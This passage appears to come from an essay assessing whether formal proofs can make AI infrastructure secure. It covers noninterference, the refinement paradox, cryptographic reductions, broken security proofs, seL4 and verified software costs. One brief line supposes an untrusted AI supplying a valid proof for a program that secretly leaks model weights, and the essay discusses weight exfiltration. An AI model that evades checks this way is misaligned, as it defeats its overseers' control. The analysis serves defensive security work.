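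The other main technique is unwinding, which reduces a claim about endless sequences of commands to claims about single commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a clean version. For each observer, the prover chooses a relation between states of the system, meaning roughly "these two states look alike to this observer". There are then three conditions to prove:

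1. If two states look alike to the observer, the observer's next command produces the same output in both.
2. If two states look alike and the system carries out the same command in both, the resulting states look alike.
3. A command from somebody who must not interfere with the observer leads to a state that looks just like the one before it.

The proof that these conditions are enough compares two machines that start in the same state. The first receives the full sequence of commands, and the second receives the same sequence with the forbidden commands deleted. When both machines carry out a command, condition 2 ensures that they still look alike to the observer. When only the first carries one out, condition 3 ensures that the observer sees no change in it, so the two still look alike. By induction they look alike at the end, so by condition 1 the observer gets the same output from both.

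A proof for the login manager would fail at the request for the accounts. Two states that differ only in the administrator's password should look the same to an ordinary user, but this request gives different outputs in the two states. Condition 1 therefore fails for that command, and the person attempting the proof knows which code to inspect. For a server with a hundred commands, that person has to check each command rather than every possible history. Barthe lists several real systems with machine-checked proofs of confidentiality, including a conference management system and seL4, the kernel of an operating system.

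### The refinement paradox

Refining an abstract description step by step into a program preserves every trace property. Once both use the same vocabulary, the program's traces are a subset of the description's traces, so if every trace of the description satisfies the entry rule, every trace of the program does too.

Refining an abstract system into a program can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so in that sense the output reveals nothing. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a correct refinement, because the abstract system could have made that choice every time.

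Jaeger and Hardin use the example of an operation that returns either true or false, with no restriction on which. The obvious refinements always return true or always return false. Their refinement instead stores a private key as a hidden number and returns true or false depending on the key's last binary digit, then moves to the next digit for the following call, so 256 calls reveal a 256-bit key. They call this the refinement paradox, though they add that the term may be an overstatement. There was little reason to expect refinement to preserve confidentiality, because refinement concerns what a result is, while confidentiality concerns how the program arrived at it.

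The same trick works in an ssh server. Near the start of every connection, before anyone has logged in, the server sends 16 bytes that are supposed to be random. If the specification allows any 16 bytes, a server can send half of its private key each time and still meet the specification. Two connections are enough to leak a key of the common 32-byte kind, and the bytes look random anyway. An attacker who has the key can pose as the server.

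Some forms of secrecy do survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are the hyperproperties that remain true when some of a system's traces are removed. One is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that start out looking alike to the observer continue to look alike. The system with three possible outputs already fails this at the abstract stage, so it would be rejected before anyone refined it. But a login server's cryptography requires some random choices that outsiders can see. The specification can treat the random bytes as an input from a named generator and compare only runs that receive the same bytes. It must then require the program to send those bytes and no others.

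A compiler can cause the same problem after the proof is finished. Barthe points out that compiler correctness is usually defined by refinement, which doesn't guarantee that the machine code preserves the source code's secrecy, and there are documented cases in which it did not.

The paradox is a serious problem for proof-carrying code. If the receiving machine checks only the entry rule, an untrusted AI can deliver a valid proof for a program that obeys the rule but still leaks the weights. Checking noninterference on the code that will run would prevent this, at least for the outputs that the observer model includes.

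### Declassification

A password login cannot satisfy strict noninterference. Suppose two copies of a login screen have different passwords and someone types the same guess into both. If the guess matches one of the passwords, one copy opens a session and the other refuses, so the output depends on the secret. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, note that an attacker learns even from a failed attempt that the guess was wrong. Noninterference forbids this leak as well as the one from the malicious login manager, which reveals a full bit per call. With 2<sup>40</sup> equally likely passwords, a failed guess reveals about a trillionth of a bit.

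Public-key login partly avoids this. The example server checks signatures against a list of public keys, so two copies of the server with different weights refuse the same people. If the specification classes that list as public, a refusal doesn't depend on any secret.

Where a system has to release something, the specification can say what. This is called declassification. Sabelfeld and Myers have the programmer name an expression *e*, an "escape hatch", whose value the program may reveal. They then weaken noninterference by one clause:

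> ∀ *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>: if *M*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *M*<sub>2</sub> and *e*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) = *e*(*M*<sub>2</sub>), then *P*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *P*(*M*<sub>2</sub>)

For a password login, *e* is whether the typed password equals the stored one. An honest login screen satisfies the weaker definition. The malicious login manager still fails it, because two passwords can both differ from the typed one and lie on opposite sides of *guess*.

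The definition also rules out programs that misuse a permitted release. In an example from Sabelfeld and Myers, a program may publish the average salary of a company's employees. If it first overwrites every salary with one person's salary, the published average is that person's salary. In another example, a shop may learn whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough money for a purchase. An attacker's program repeats this check with prices set to successive powers of two and obtains the exact balance one bit at a time. Both programs fail the test because it evaluates *e* only on the initial memory.

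The definition does not, however, limit how often somebody may run an honest program. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who asks for different digits each time can collect the whole number. Sabelfeld and Sands recommend considering what a release contains, who controls it, and where in the system and when it happens. Rushby's work addresses where information is released. In his example of an encryption device, information may pass from the secret side to the public side only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for message headers. His theorem can show that there is no third path, but specifying what the two permitted components must do is a separate problem.

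### What the server's specification needs

The server with the model weights needs a secrecy rule as well as the entry and enrolment rules. One version is:

> Suppose the server holds different weights in two runs but receives the same messages and random bytes in both. If an observer never has permission to read the weights, and the model's specified answers to that observer are the same in both runs, then the observer sees the same messages at the same times in both.

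The entry rule is still necessary because the secrecy rule depends on the server correctly identifying who has permission. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly say that their approach does not address authentication.

The secrecy rule needs the clause about answers because a server that runs the model for users cannot keep its outputs independent of the weights. The clause has to refer to exact answers because language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones. If the specification accepts any likely word, the program is free to choose among them, as it was free to choose the order of the account list, and a malicious program could use those choices to spell out the weights. Even with exact answers, an attacker who collects enough of them can learn something about the weights or train another model to imitate the answers, and the secrecy rule allows this.

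Because the weights are large, limiting how many bytes the server may send out per day can slow their theft. Such a limit is an ordinary trace property, so it is easy to state and survives refinement. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte per day, copying them out over the network takes nearly three years, unless the attacker can compress them. The limit does not protect a 32-byte private key, which is far smaller than the daily allowance.

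Adding the server's private key to the rule's list of secrets would not protect it either. The server publishes the matching public key, and in practice two different private keys never share one. This means no two runs look the same from outside but differ in the private key, so a program that prints its private key would satisfy the rule. Sabelfeld and Sands point out the same gap for passwords. Under Sabelfeld and Myers's definition, a program allowed to publish a scrambled form of a password may publish the password itself whenever no other password scrambles to the same value. These definitions assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A private key is safe only because working it out from the public key would take far too long, so a specification that protects it must limit what the attacker can compute.

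## What a proof about credentials rests on

It can be proved with certainty that login code accepts only valid credentials, but an outsider could still guess one. When access depends on a secret, the strongest true claim is therefore that outsiders are very unlikely to get in. For public-key login, even that claim depends on an unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

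Guessing is the simplest attack. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds with probability 1 in 100,000. A random 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. An attacker who makes 2<sup>60</sup> tries, which takes about 37 years at a billion per second, succeeds with probability 2<sup>60</sup>/2<sup>128</sup> = 2<sup>−68</sup>, or about 1 in 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. These figures hold however clever the attacker is, provided the secret is truly random and nothing else leaks.

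However, they apply to one account at a time. If a million users have six-digit codes and an attacker tries ten codes on each account, the attacker will get into about ten accounts. The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes point out in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that the classic definitions of security for encryption and signatures all assumed a single user.

An attacker who knows a public key can test candidate private keys on their own computers, where no server limits the number of tries, and can use mathematics to search faster. For Ed25519, a common type of ssh key, the best known method on ordinary computers takes roughly 2<sup>126</sup> steps, against about 2<sup>252</sup> for trying every key. Victor Shoup proved that methods that ignore how the underlying numbers are represented cannot do much better. But attackers can use the representation, so his theorem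 does not rule out a faster method.

### Games, reductions and losses

A cryptographic security proof starts by defining a break as winning a game. The usual game for signatures dates from 1984:

1. A referee generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary chooses messages, up to some limit, and the referee signs them.
3. The adversary produces a message and a signature. It wins if the signature verifies and the referee never signed that message.

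The second step is deliberately generous to the adversary. If an administrator connects to a malicious server by mistake, that server can influence what the administrator's computer signs, so the game lets the adversary choose everything the computer signs. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning. In games where it must tell which of two messages the referee encrypted, random guessing wins half the time, so only the excess over one half counts as advantage.

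The proof then shows that anyone who can win the game can also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. The procedure that turns a winning adversary into a solution is called a reduction.

Full Domain Hash, one of the simplest signature schemes, has a short one. The scheme uses a function *f* that anyone can compute but only the holder of the private key can reverse, and a hash function *h* that scrambles a message into a number. The signature on a message *m* is the number *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *h*(*m*). Suppose somebody has a program that forges signatures and wants to reverse *f* at a given value *y* without the private key. They can do this:

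1. Run the forger and play the referee. The proof treats *h* as a random function that the forger can evaluate only by asking the referee.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, pick a random *x* and answer *f*(*x*). The answer looks random, and *x* is a valid signature on that message, so the referee can supply it if the forger asks for one.
3. For one question, chosen at random in advance, answer *y* instead.
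4. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is a number *s* with *f*(*s*) = *y*, which solves the problem.

This works only if the forger's message matches the choice made in step 3, which has a 1/*q* chance if the forger asks *q* questions. If nobody can reverse *f* with probability above 2<sup>−128</sup> in the time available, the proof limits the probability of a forgery to *q* × 2<sup>−128</sup>. When *q* is 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, the bound is 2<sup>−98</sup>, which is still tiny. But a fast computer can compute a billion hashes in about a second, and with 2<sup>60</sup> hashes the bound rises to 2<sup>−68</sup>. For the version based on RSA, Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a reduction whose loss depends on how many signatures the forger sees, and an administrator logs in far fewer than a billion times.

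A reduction is called tight when the adversary's probability of winning, *p*<sub>A</sub>, is at most slightly higher than the probability of solving the hard problem in nearly the same time, *p*<sub>B</sub>. Barthe writes this as *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>B</sub> + ε, where ε is very small.

Many reductions are far from tight. Ed25519 is a variant of Schnorr's signature scheme, and Koblitz and Menezes describe the known reductions for that scheme as highly non-tight. A loose reduction isn't an attack and may only mean that nobody has found a better proof, but ignoring the loss can be a mistake. The signature scheme MQDSS had a proof that made no claim about any particular key size. Its designers picked sizes they expected would take 2<sup>128</sup> operations to break, and in 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found a way to forge signatures in 2<sup>95</sup>.

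The proof for Full Domain Hash also treats the hash function as random, which no real hash function is. Koblitz and Menezes, who are sceptical about most things in this field, thought this idealisation was fairly harmless because in two decades it had failed only for contrived schemes. But Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warns in *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. His series discusses a 2025 attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, who made a fairly standard proof system accept false statements whichever hash function it used. Their attack needs a statement that involves computing the hash function itself, so it doesn't apply to login signatures.

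### Proofs that treat encryption as perfect

Symbolic proofs do not involve probability. In the symbolic model, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in the early 1980s, messages are algebraic expressions rather than strings of bits. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, copy and rearrange messages, but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. *Cryptis* (Azevedo de Amorim, Ahmed and Gaboardi, 2025) uses a version in which cryptographic operations are perfect black boxes and nobody can guess a key. In this version, it can be literally impossible to gain access without valid credentials, as Tegmark and Omohundro want.

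These proofs are good at catching mistakes in what the messages contain. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978, two people prove who they are by decrypting random numbers. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant, here called Mallory, could pose as Alice without breaking any encryption:

1. Alice starts a session with Mallory by sending her name and a random number, encrypted for Mallory.
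2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on.
3. Bob thinks Alice is calling. He replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply but passes it to her.
4. Alice takes the reply for Mallory's and returns Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory encrypts the number for Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

Lowe's repair puts Bob's name in the reply in step 3, so Alice notices that it didn't come from Mallory. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of the repaired protocol, and another for a protocol that, like ssh, combines a fresh key exchange with signatures. They reuse such proofs to show that a client of a storage server reads back the value it last stored, as long as it hasn't changed that value since. For the protocol with signatures, they also prove that session keys stay secret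 even if an attacker steals the long-term keys after the login.

A symbolic proof for the example server would rule out mistakes like the one Lowe found. It would remain valid even if the signature scheme were weak, because the model assumes that signatures cannot be forged. Only a computational proof, with a game and a reduction, covers attackers who work on the actual bits.

### Why no public-key login has an unconditional proof

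Anyone can quickly check a possible private key by signing a test message with it and verifying the signature with the public key. Problems whose answers a computer can check quickly belong to a class called NP, and those it can solve quickly belong to a class called P, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P equalled NP, a program could quickly find a private key one bit at a time, by determining whether any matching key starts with 0, fixing the first bit accordingly, and repeating this for each later bit. A proof that no fast program can find the key would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which has been an open question since 1971.

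Even settling that question would not be enough, because the answer might show only that some instances of a problem are hard, while secure login requires almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Real keys also have a fixed length, so a proof would have to show that no computation of fewer than, say, 2<sup>100</sup> steps finds the key. Mathematicians are far from proving this. For general circuits, the best lower bound proved for a specific function in NP is a little over three logic gates per input bit, or about 800 gates for a 256-bit input.

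Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't help much. For keys of a fixed length, there is a proof either that some attack program up to a given size works or that none does, because a computer could in principle try them all. But nobody could ever write that proof down or check it.

Unconditional proofs exist for one-time authentication, in which the two sides share fresh random numbers in advance. In one such scheme, the session's identifier is a number *m* below a prime *p* of about 2<sup>128</sup>. The administrator and the server share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, both below *p*, and the administrator logs in by sending the tag *t* = *am* + *b*, reduced modulo *p*.

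Suppose an attacker sees *m* and *t* and wants the tag for another session, *m*′. For each possible *a*, exactly one *b* fits *m* and *t*, so every *a* is still equally likely. The correct new tag is *t* + *a*(*m*′ − *m*), which is different for each *a*. Any guess is therefore right with probability 1/*p*, about 2<sup>−128</sup>, regardless of the attacker's computing power.

The numbers work only once, because two tags made with the same *a* and *b* give two equations from which an attacker can solve for both. Each login uses up 32 bytes, so a million logins need only 32 megabytes. The other costs are worse:

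- Somebody has to carry the random numbers to each administrator. Sending them over an ordinary encrypted connection would bring the unproved assumption back.
- The server has to store the same secrets as the administrators, so anyone who reads its copy can log in as them. With public-key login, the server's list of keys is useless to a thief.
- An attacker could take over the connection after the login, so every later message needs a tag and more shared numbers. Keeping the messages secret without any assumption takes a bit of shared key for every bit of data.

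This could be workable for a few administrators typing commands, but sending a terabyte of weights to another data centre would use up a terabyte of shared random numbers.

### Proofs that did not protect

The WPA2 standard protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake a device uses to join such a network keeps the new encryption key secret and confirms the identities of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to decrypt traffic on these networks despite this proof.

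The third message of the handshake tells the device to install the key, and the access point resends it if no acknowledgement arrives. An attacker can block the acknowledgement, and a vulnerable device that receives the message twice installs the same key twice. Each installation resets the counter that makes the encryption of every packet different. Two packets encrypted with the same key and counter reveal how their contents differ, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one can read the other. The theorem was still true, because the key stays secret and nobody impersonates anyone, but the model behind it did not include when a device installs a key.

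Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar problem with Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a key by exchanging points on a curve, then each displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof in which the number depends on both the *x* and *y* coordinates of the points, but in the real protocol it depends only on the *x* coordinates. Nine years later Biham and Neumann published an attack in which an attacker between the devices replaces both *y* coordinates with zero. The displayed numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker also knows.

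The same omissions affect proofs about logins. Halevi and Krawczyk proved a password login protocol secure against an attacker who contacts the server in Alice's name, but the definition of security included only one user. Boyarsky then constructed a case in which an attacker watches Alice log in, contacts the server as a second user, Bob, and learns Alice's password.

ssh has its own example. In 2002 Wei Dai described a weakness in how ssh linked encrypted packets together, and Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre proved that modified versions were secure. Their model decrypted each packet in a single step, but a real server decrypts the packet's length first and then waits for that many bytes. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson sent a captured block of ciphertext as the start of a new packet and counted the bytes that the server took before it complained, which revealed part of the original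 text. Against OpenSSH, they could recover 32 bits about once in 260,000 attempts.

OCB2, an encryption method that also detects tampering, had a security proof that was wrong. Phillip Rogaway published the method in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who gets one suitable message encrypted can turn the result into a different message that the recipient accepts as genuine, using only a few bitwise additions. Other researchers soon extended the attack to read encrypted messages. The proof relied on a component that is secure only if its two modes of use stay separate, but OCB2 mixed them when it processed the final block.

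Errors like this are common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable flawed proofs for protocols of practical importance, seven of them published at two of the field's leading conferences, and then list dozens more. The error in the proof for OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame conference deadlines and the fact that reviewers aren't expected to read the proofs, which are usually in an appendix. Many of these errors led to no attack, though. In 2012, researchers found a mistake in the proof for GCM, which now encrypts much of the web's traffic, and repaired the proof with a somewhat weaker security bound.

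SIKE, a candidate key exchange scheme meant to resist quantum computers, failed because its security assumption was false. Its proof assumed that it is hard to find a hidden map between two curves, even when given where the map sends certain points. In July 2022, a few weeks after the US standards agency NIST had advanced SIKE to the next round of its competition, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru combined that extra information with a theorem from 1997 and recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. There had been signs of trouble, since two close variants of the problem, which other schemes relied on, had been broken in 2019 and 2021.

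### Moving to post-quantum login

New schemes are needed because a large quantum computer could work out private keys from today's public keys. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and OpenSSH has partly switched to post-quantum methods. Since 2022, its default key exchange has combined an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both, which is a sensible precaution after SIKE was broken. Version 10.1, from October 2025, warns users when a connection lacks this protection, but it still had no post-quantum keys for login. Key exchange is more urgent because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it years later, whereas forging a login requires a working quantum computer at the time.

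OpenSSH's current default relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Supporters of lattice cryptography often stress that it has a special kind of proof, which relates typical instances of one problem to the hardest instances of another. Koblitz and Menezes report a calculation that the best-known theorem of this kind has a loss factor of 2<sup>504</sup> for reasonable key sizes, so it gives no practical assurance at those sizes. People trust these schemes, like the older ones, mainly because years of attempts to break them have failed.

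### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai fears that someone will prove an AI design safe, and that the proof or its definition of safety will turn out to be wrong. He says such errors are common in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to write security proofs. In 2024 he raised this with Omohundro, adding that cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the ones Omohundro wants to formalise.

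MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from a research institute that works on AI safety, drew the same lesson. One of its examples is a signature scheme that fell because of an undetected error in a four-page proof. (The article names the wrong one of two schemes from the same paper, a slip that Koblitz and Menezes also made and later corrected.)

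Cryptographers disagree about how much the record matters. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to their field, and they would now like to drop the term "provable security". Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called their claims "utterly wrong". The disagreement is partly about the term, since Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise and that they rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They seem to be right about the term, at least for readers who take "provably secure" to mean that nobody can break in.

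Dai grants that proofs of ordinary program correctness fail less often than proofs about cryptography. Testing weeds out most incorrect programs before anyone tries to prove them correct, and correctness is easier to define than security. The login server needs both kinds of proof. Enforcing the entry rule depends mostly on correct code, so Dai's objection applies more strongly to the claim that outsiders can't produce a valid signature.

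Omohundro replies that AI-driven attacks will exploit any rule that nobody has proved robust, so people should start now to define the classes of attack and the properties to prove. He also wants cryptography that is not "vulnerable to mathematical attacks" and expects AI to do most of the proving.

Machine checking would help with faulty proofs. A proof checker would probably have rejected the argument for OCB2, and Barthe reports that researchers have since extended a machine-checked proof for OAEP down to assembly code. Machine checking would help less with faulty definitions. An option in TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, already had both automated and handwritten proofs in 2019. That year, Drucker and Gueron found that an attacker could reflect a client's messages back to it and mislead it about whom it was talking to. A checker would also have accepted SIKE's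 reduction, because the reduction was correct.

AI may also make the assumptions less safe. The main evidence that a problem is hard is that capable people have tried to solve it and failed, and the theorem that broke SIKE had been in print for 25 years before anyone used it for that attack. A system that has read the whole mathematical literature might find such connections much sooner. There are also early signs of AI catching errors in proofs. In 2026 Google researchers reported that a Gemini model had found a serious gap in a new cryptography preprint. The definition required a property to hold perfectly, but the construction provided it only with high probability.

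## What has been proved about real software, and at what cost

The second premise is that people, with AI's help, can soon produce real software with a checked proof that it meets its specification. Before AI could help, progress was slow. In the 1970s a group at SRI International, a research institute in California, designed the Provably Secure Operating System and specified it layer by layer in a formal language, but never completed a substantial proof about working code. A team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix, and after about five person-years had finished roughly 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Nobody completed such a proof for a general-purpose operating system kernel until 2009.

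### seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug there can undo every other protection on the machine. Linux's kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control and leaves the rest, including device drivers and file systems, to ordinary programs. seL4, the microkernel that a team in Sydney verified in 2009, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C.

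Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how.
2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
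3. The C code is a separate version that the team wrote by hand for speed.
4. The binary is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C code.

A refinement proof connects each version to the one before it. The prover chooses a relation *R* between the states of the two versions, with *R*(*a*, *c*) meaning roughly that the detailed state *c* represents the abstract state *a*. The proof then has to show, for every step the detailed version can take:

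> if *R*(*a*, *c*) and *c* → *c*′, then ∃ *a*′ such that *a* → *a*′ and *R*(*a*′, *c*′)

By induction, every run of the C code matches some run of the abstract specification. No run of the abstract specification overflows a buffer, so the C code can't either. People guided the first two of these proofs by hand. For the last, automatic tools compare the C code with the binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this proof for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, neither of which is common in data centres.

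A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification itself is insecure, so the team proved separate security theorems about the specification. In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a region of memory, only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and what the holder may do with it. The integrity theorem states that a program cannot change data unless its capabilities allow it. A companion theorem states that no program can gain more authority than the system's policy allows through programs passing capabilities to one another. Harrison and colleagues had expected people to settle this kind of question for particular systems, as the team did for seL4.

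The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. Refinement can destroy secrecy, so the team first had to rid the abstract specification of nondeterminism that programs could observe. The theorem doesn't cover timing, and it applies only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. According to seL4's own summary of the proofs, the security theorems also require a correct setup. They don't isolate two programs that have been given write access to each other.

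In 2009, the seL4 proofs ran to 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. *PROMISE* (2026) gives a similar ratio for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, with nearly 200,000 lines of proof for under 7,000 lines of code. The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the verification at about 20 of them. Designing and writing the kernel took about two. Nearly half of the verification effort went into general tools and methods, so a second kernel of this kind would have taken less work. The security theorems also took much less work than the first proof, because the team could prove them about the abstract specification.

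Trustworthy Systems has put the cost of verified critical software at $200–400 per line. OpenSSH has on the order of 100,000 lines, so verifying it at that rate would cost $20–40 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because larger programs have more parts that interact, but a large AI company could afford it. At the same rate, verifying a Linux kernel of 40 million lines would cost $8–16 billion.

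### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers publish their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct, and so are 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as the model predicts and nobody has tampered with it. This includes the caches and the unit that translates memory addresses.
- The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally. Isabelle checks the conditions they listed but can't tell whether the list is complete.
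- No device other than the processor writes to memory it shouldn't.
- For confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers write that they know this is false.

The assumption about devices is a problem for the server that holds the model weights. Network cards and disks normally read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could have the network card overwrite the kernel. The developers write that the proof holds only if the drivers for such devices are also verified. Many machines have a hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the verified versions accounts for it. The version of seL4 that uses several processor cores at once is also unverified, and a server could hardly run a large model on one core.

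Heiser (2026), a long-standing leader of the seL4 project, expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by the middle of 2026. The verification company Proofcraft has since finished it, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The developers say nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009.

But seL4 has no user accounts, keys, network connections or files. When an administrator logs in, some program running on seL4 has to read the network messages, check the signature and pass on a capability that grants access to the weights. If that program gives the capability to a stranger, the kernel will let the stranger access the weights, even though the kernel is working correctly.

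### Following a login through the machine

Verified versions exist for most of the parts that a login needs:

| Part | Verified version | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic routines | HACL\*, Fiat Cryptography, libcrux | Firefox, Chrome, Linux, part of OpenSSH |
| Message parser | EverParse | Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Login protocol | research versions of TLS and ssh | no widely used server |
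| Authorisation policy | a model of Amazon's Cedar | Amazon's cloud, with an engine that is tested against the model |
| Kernel | seL4 | mainly cars and defence systems |
| Hypervisor | SeKVM, Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | SeKVM in research, Amazon's in its cloud |

Among verified software, cryptographic routines are the most widely used. They are short, their specifications are mathematical formulas, and a browser maker can replace one without changing the rest of the browser. OpenSSH takes the post-quantum half of its default key exchange from libcrux, a library whose developers have verified much of its code. However, OpenSSH checks Ed25519 signatures with older reference code that has no such proof, and the rule "no access without valid credentials" depends most directly on that check.

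EverParse generates C code from a description of a message format, with a proof that the code accepts only well-formed messages and never reads past the end of a message. Iammongkol and colleagues used it for their web gate, and Microsoft uses it to check network traffic between virtual machines in its cloud.

Of the components in the table, the protocol has the weakest results. Researchers at Microsoft and the French institute Inria built a verified implementation of TLS, and in 2013 David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet generated part of an ssh implementation from a model with a computational security proof. Neither replaced the programs that people run. A protocol implementation has to support old clients and many options, and it changes often. Each change can require new proofs.

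Cedar is a language in which a company can write rules about who may do what. It allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. Barthe lists it among the access-control systems with machine-checked proofs, but the proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, and the engine that answers real requests is a separate program written in Rust. Amazon runs both on millions of random requests and compares the answers. This is a good way to find accidental bugs, but an attacker needs only one request on which the two differ, and random testing could easily miss it. Iammongkol and colleagues avoid this gap by generating their gate's code from the specification, but their policy language is simpler. Like Cedar, their system does not check who is logging in.

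A hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one computer. A team at Columbia University rearranged KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, so that a core of under 4,000 lines controls access to memory. They proved that this core keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact even if an attacker takes over the rest of Linux. A later proof covers how multicore Arm processors reorder reads and writes. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component for its newest Arm servers, with proofs that it keeps customers' virtual machines apart. If the weights are on a rented machine, this isolation helps keep other tenants out, but it doesn't affect who can log in.

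Nobody appears to have verified the complete path for a server that people reach over ssh. Iammongkol and colleagues come fairly close for web requests. Their system runs on seL4 and has verified code from the raw request to the access decision. It can hold the full access list of a real firewall, which covers 420 web addresses. The system relies on twelve stated assumptions and on an unverified program that assigns each session its role.

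Researchers have gone further with smaller systems. In 2014 a Microsoft team published Ironclad Apps, a set of small services, including a password hasher, verified down to machine instructions along with their operating system, network driver and cryptography. In 2024 Andres Erbsen, Adam Chlipala and colleagues published a proof that a garage-door opener obeys only network messages authenticated with public-key cryptography. One theorem connects the network packets, the mathematics of elliptic curves and the machine code. This is nearly the property that Tegmark and Omohundro want, but the proof assumes that attackers cannot forge the cryptographic authentication. The device also does only one thing and has no accounts, file system or other programs. Extending the theorem to the login server would require much more proof of the same kind, but there is no obvious fundamental obstacle.

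### Attacks on a verified drone and helicopter

From 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested these methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Trustworthy Systems contributed seL4. DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to try to break in.

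The red team easily took over the original quadcopter. Developers then worked on the software for about 18 months. The red team was given the new source code and six weeks to attack it, but could not take control. On the helicopter, seL4 divided one of the computers into separate compartments, one of which ran ordinary Linux and camera software. The red team was given full administrator rights inside that compartment. They could crash it but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

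This is better evidence than most verified software has, because capable people were trying to make it fail and had more access than a real attacker normally starts with. But six weeks is short, and the engineers also removed features and rewrote code in safer languages, so the result can't be credited to the proofs alone. The helicopter test checked whether the system could contain an intruder who was already inside, and it worked because the camera software did not need access to the flight controls. On the example server, the program that runs the model needs the weights, so an attacker who takes over that program has them, no matter how well the kernel isolates it from everything else.

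### Proofs and programs written by AI

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro could cite only AI that proved mathematical theorems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) reports that such systems had improved from 21% to over 82% on MetaMath theorems within a few years. By August 2025 one prover had reached 99.6% on a standard set of competition problems, and with a separate geometry program it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

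Bursuc and colleagues tested nine language models on the skill needed for the login server, which is writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages after each failure. In his talk, Tegmark quoted success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model reached 68%, 31% and 18%.

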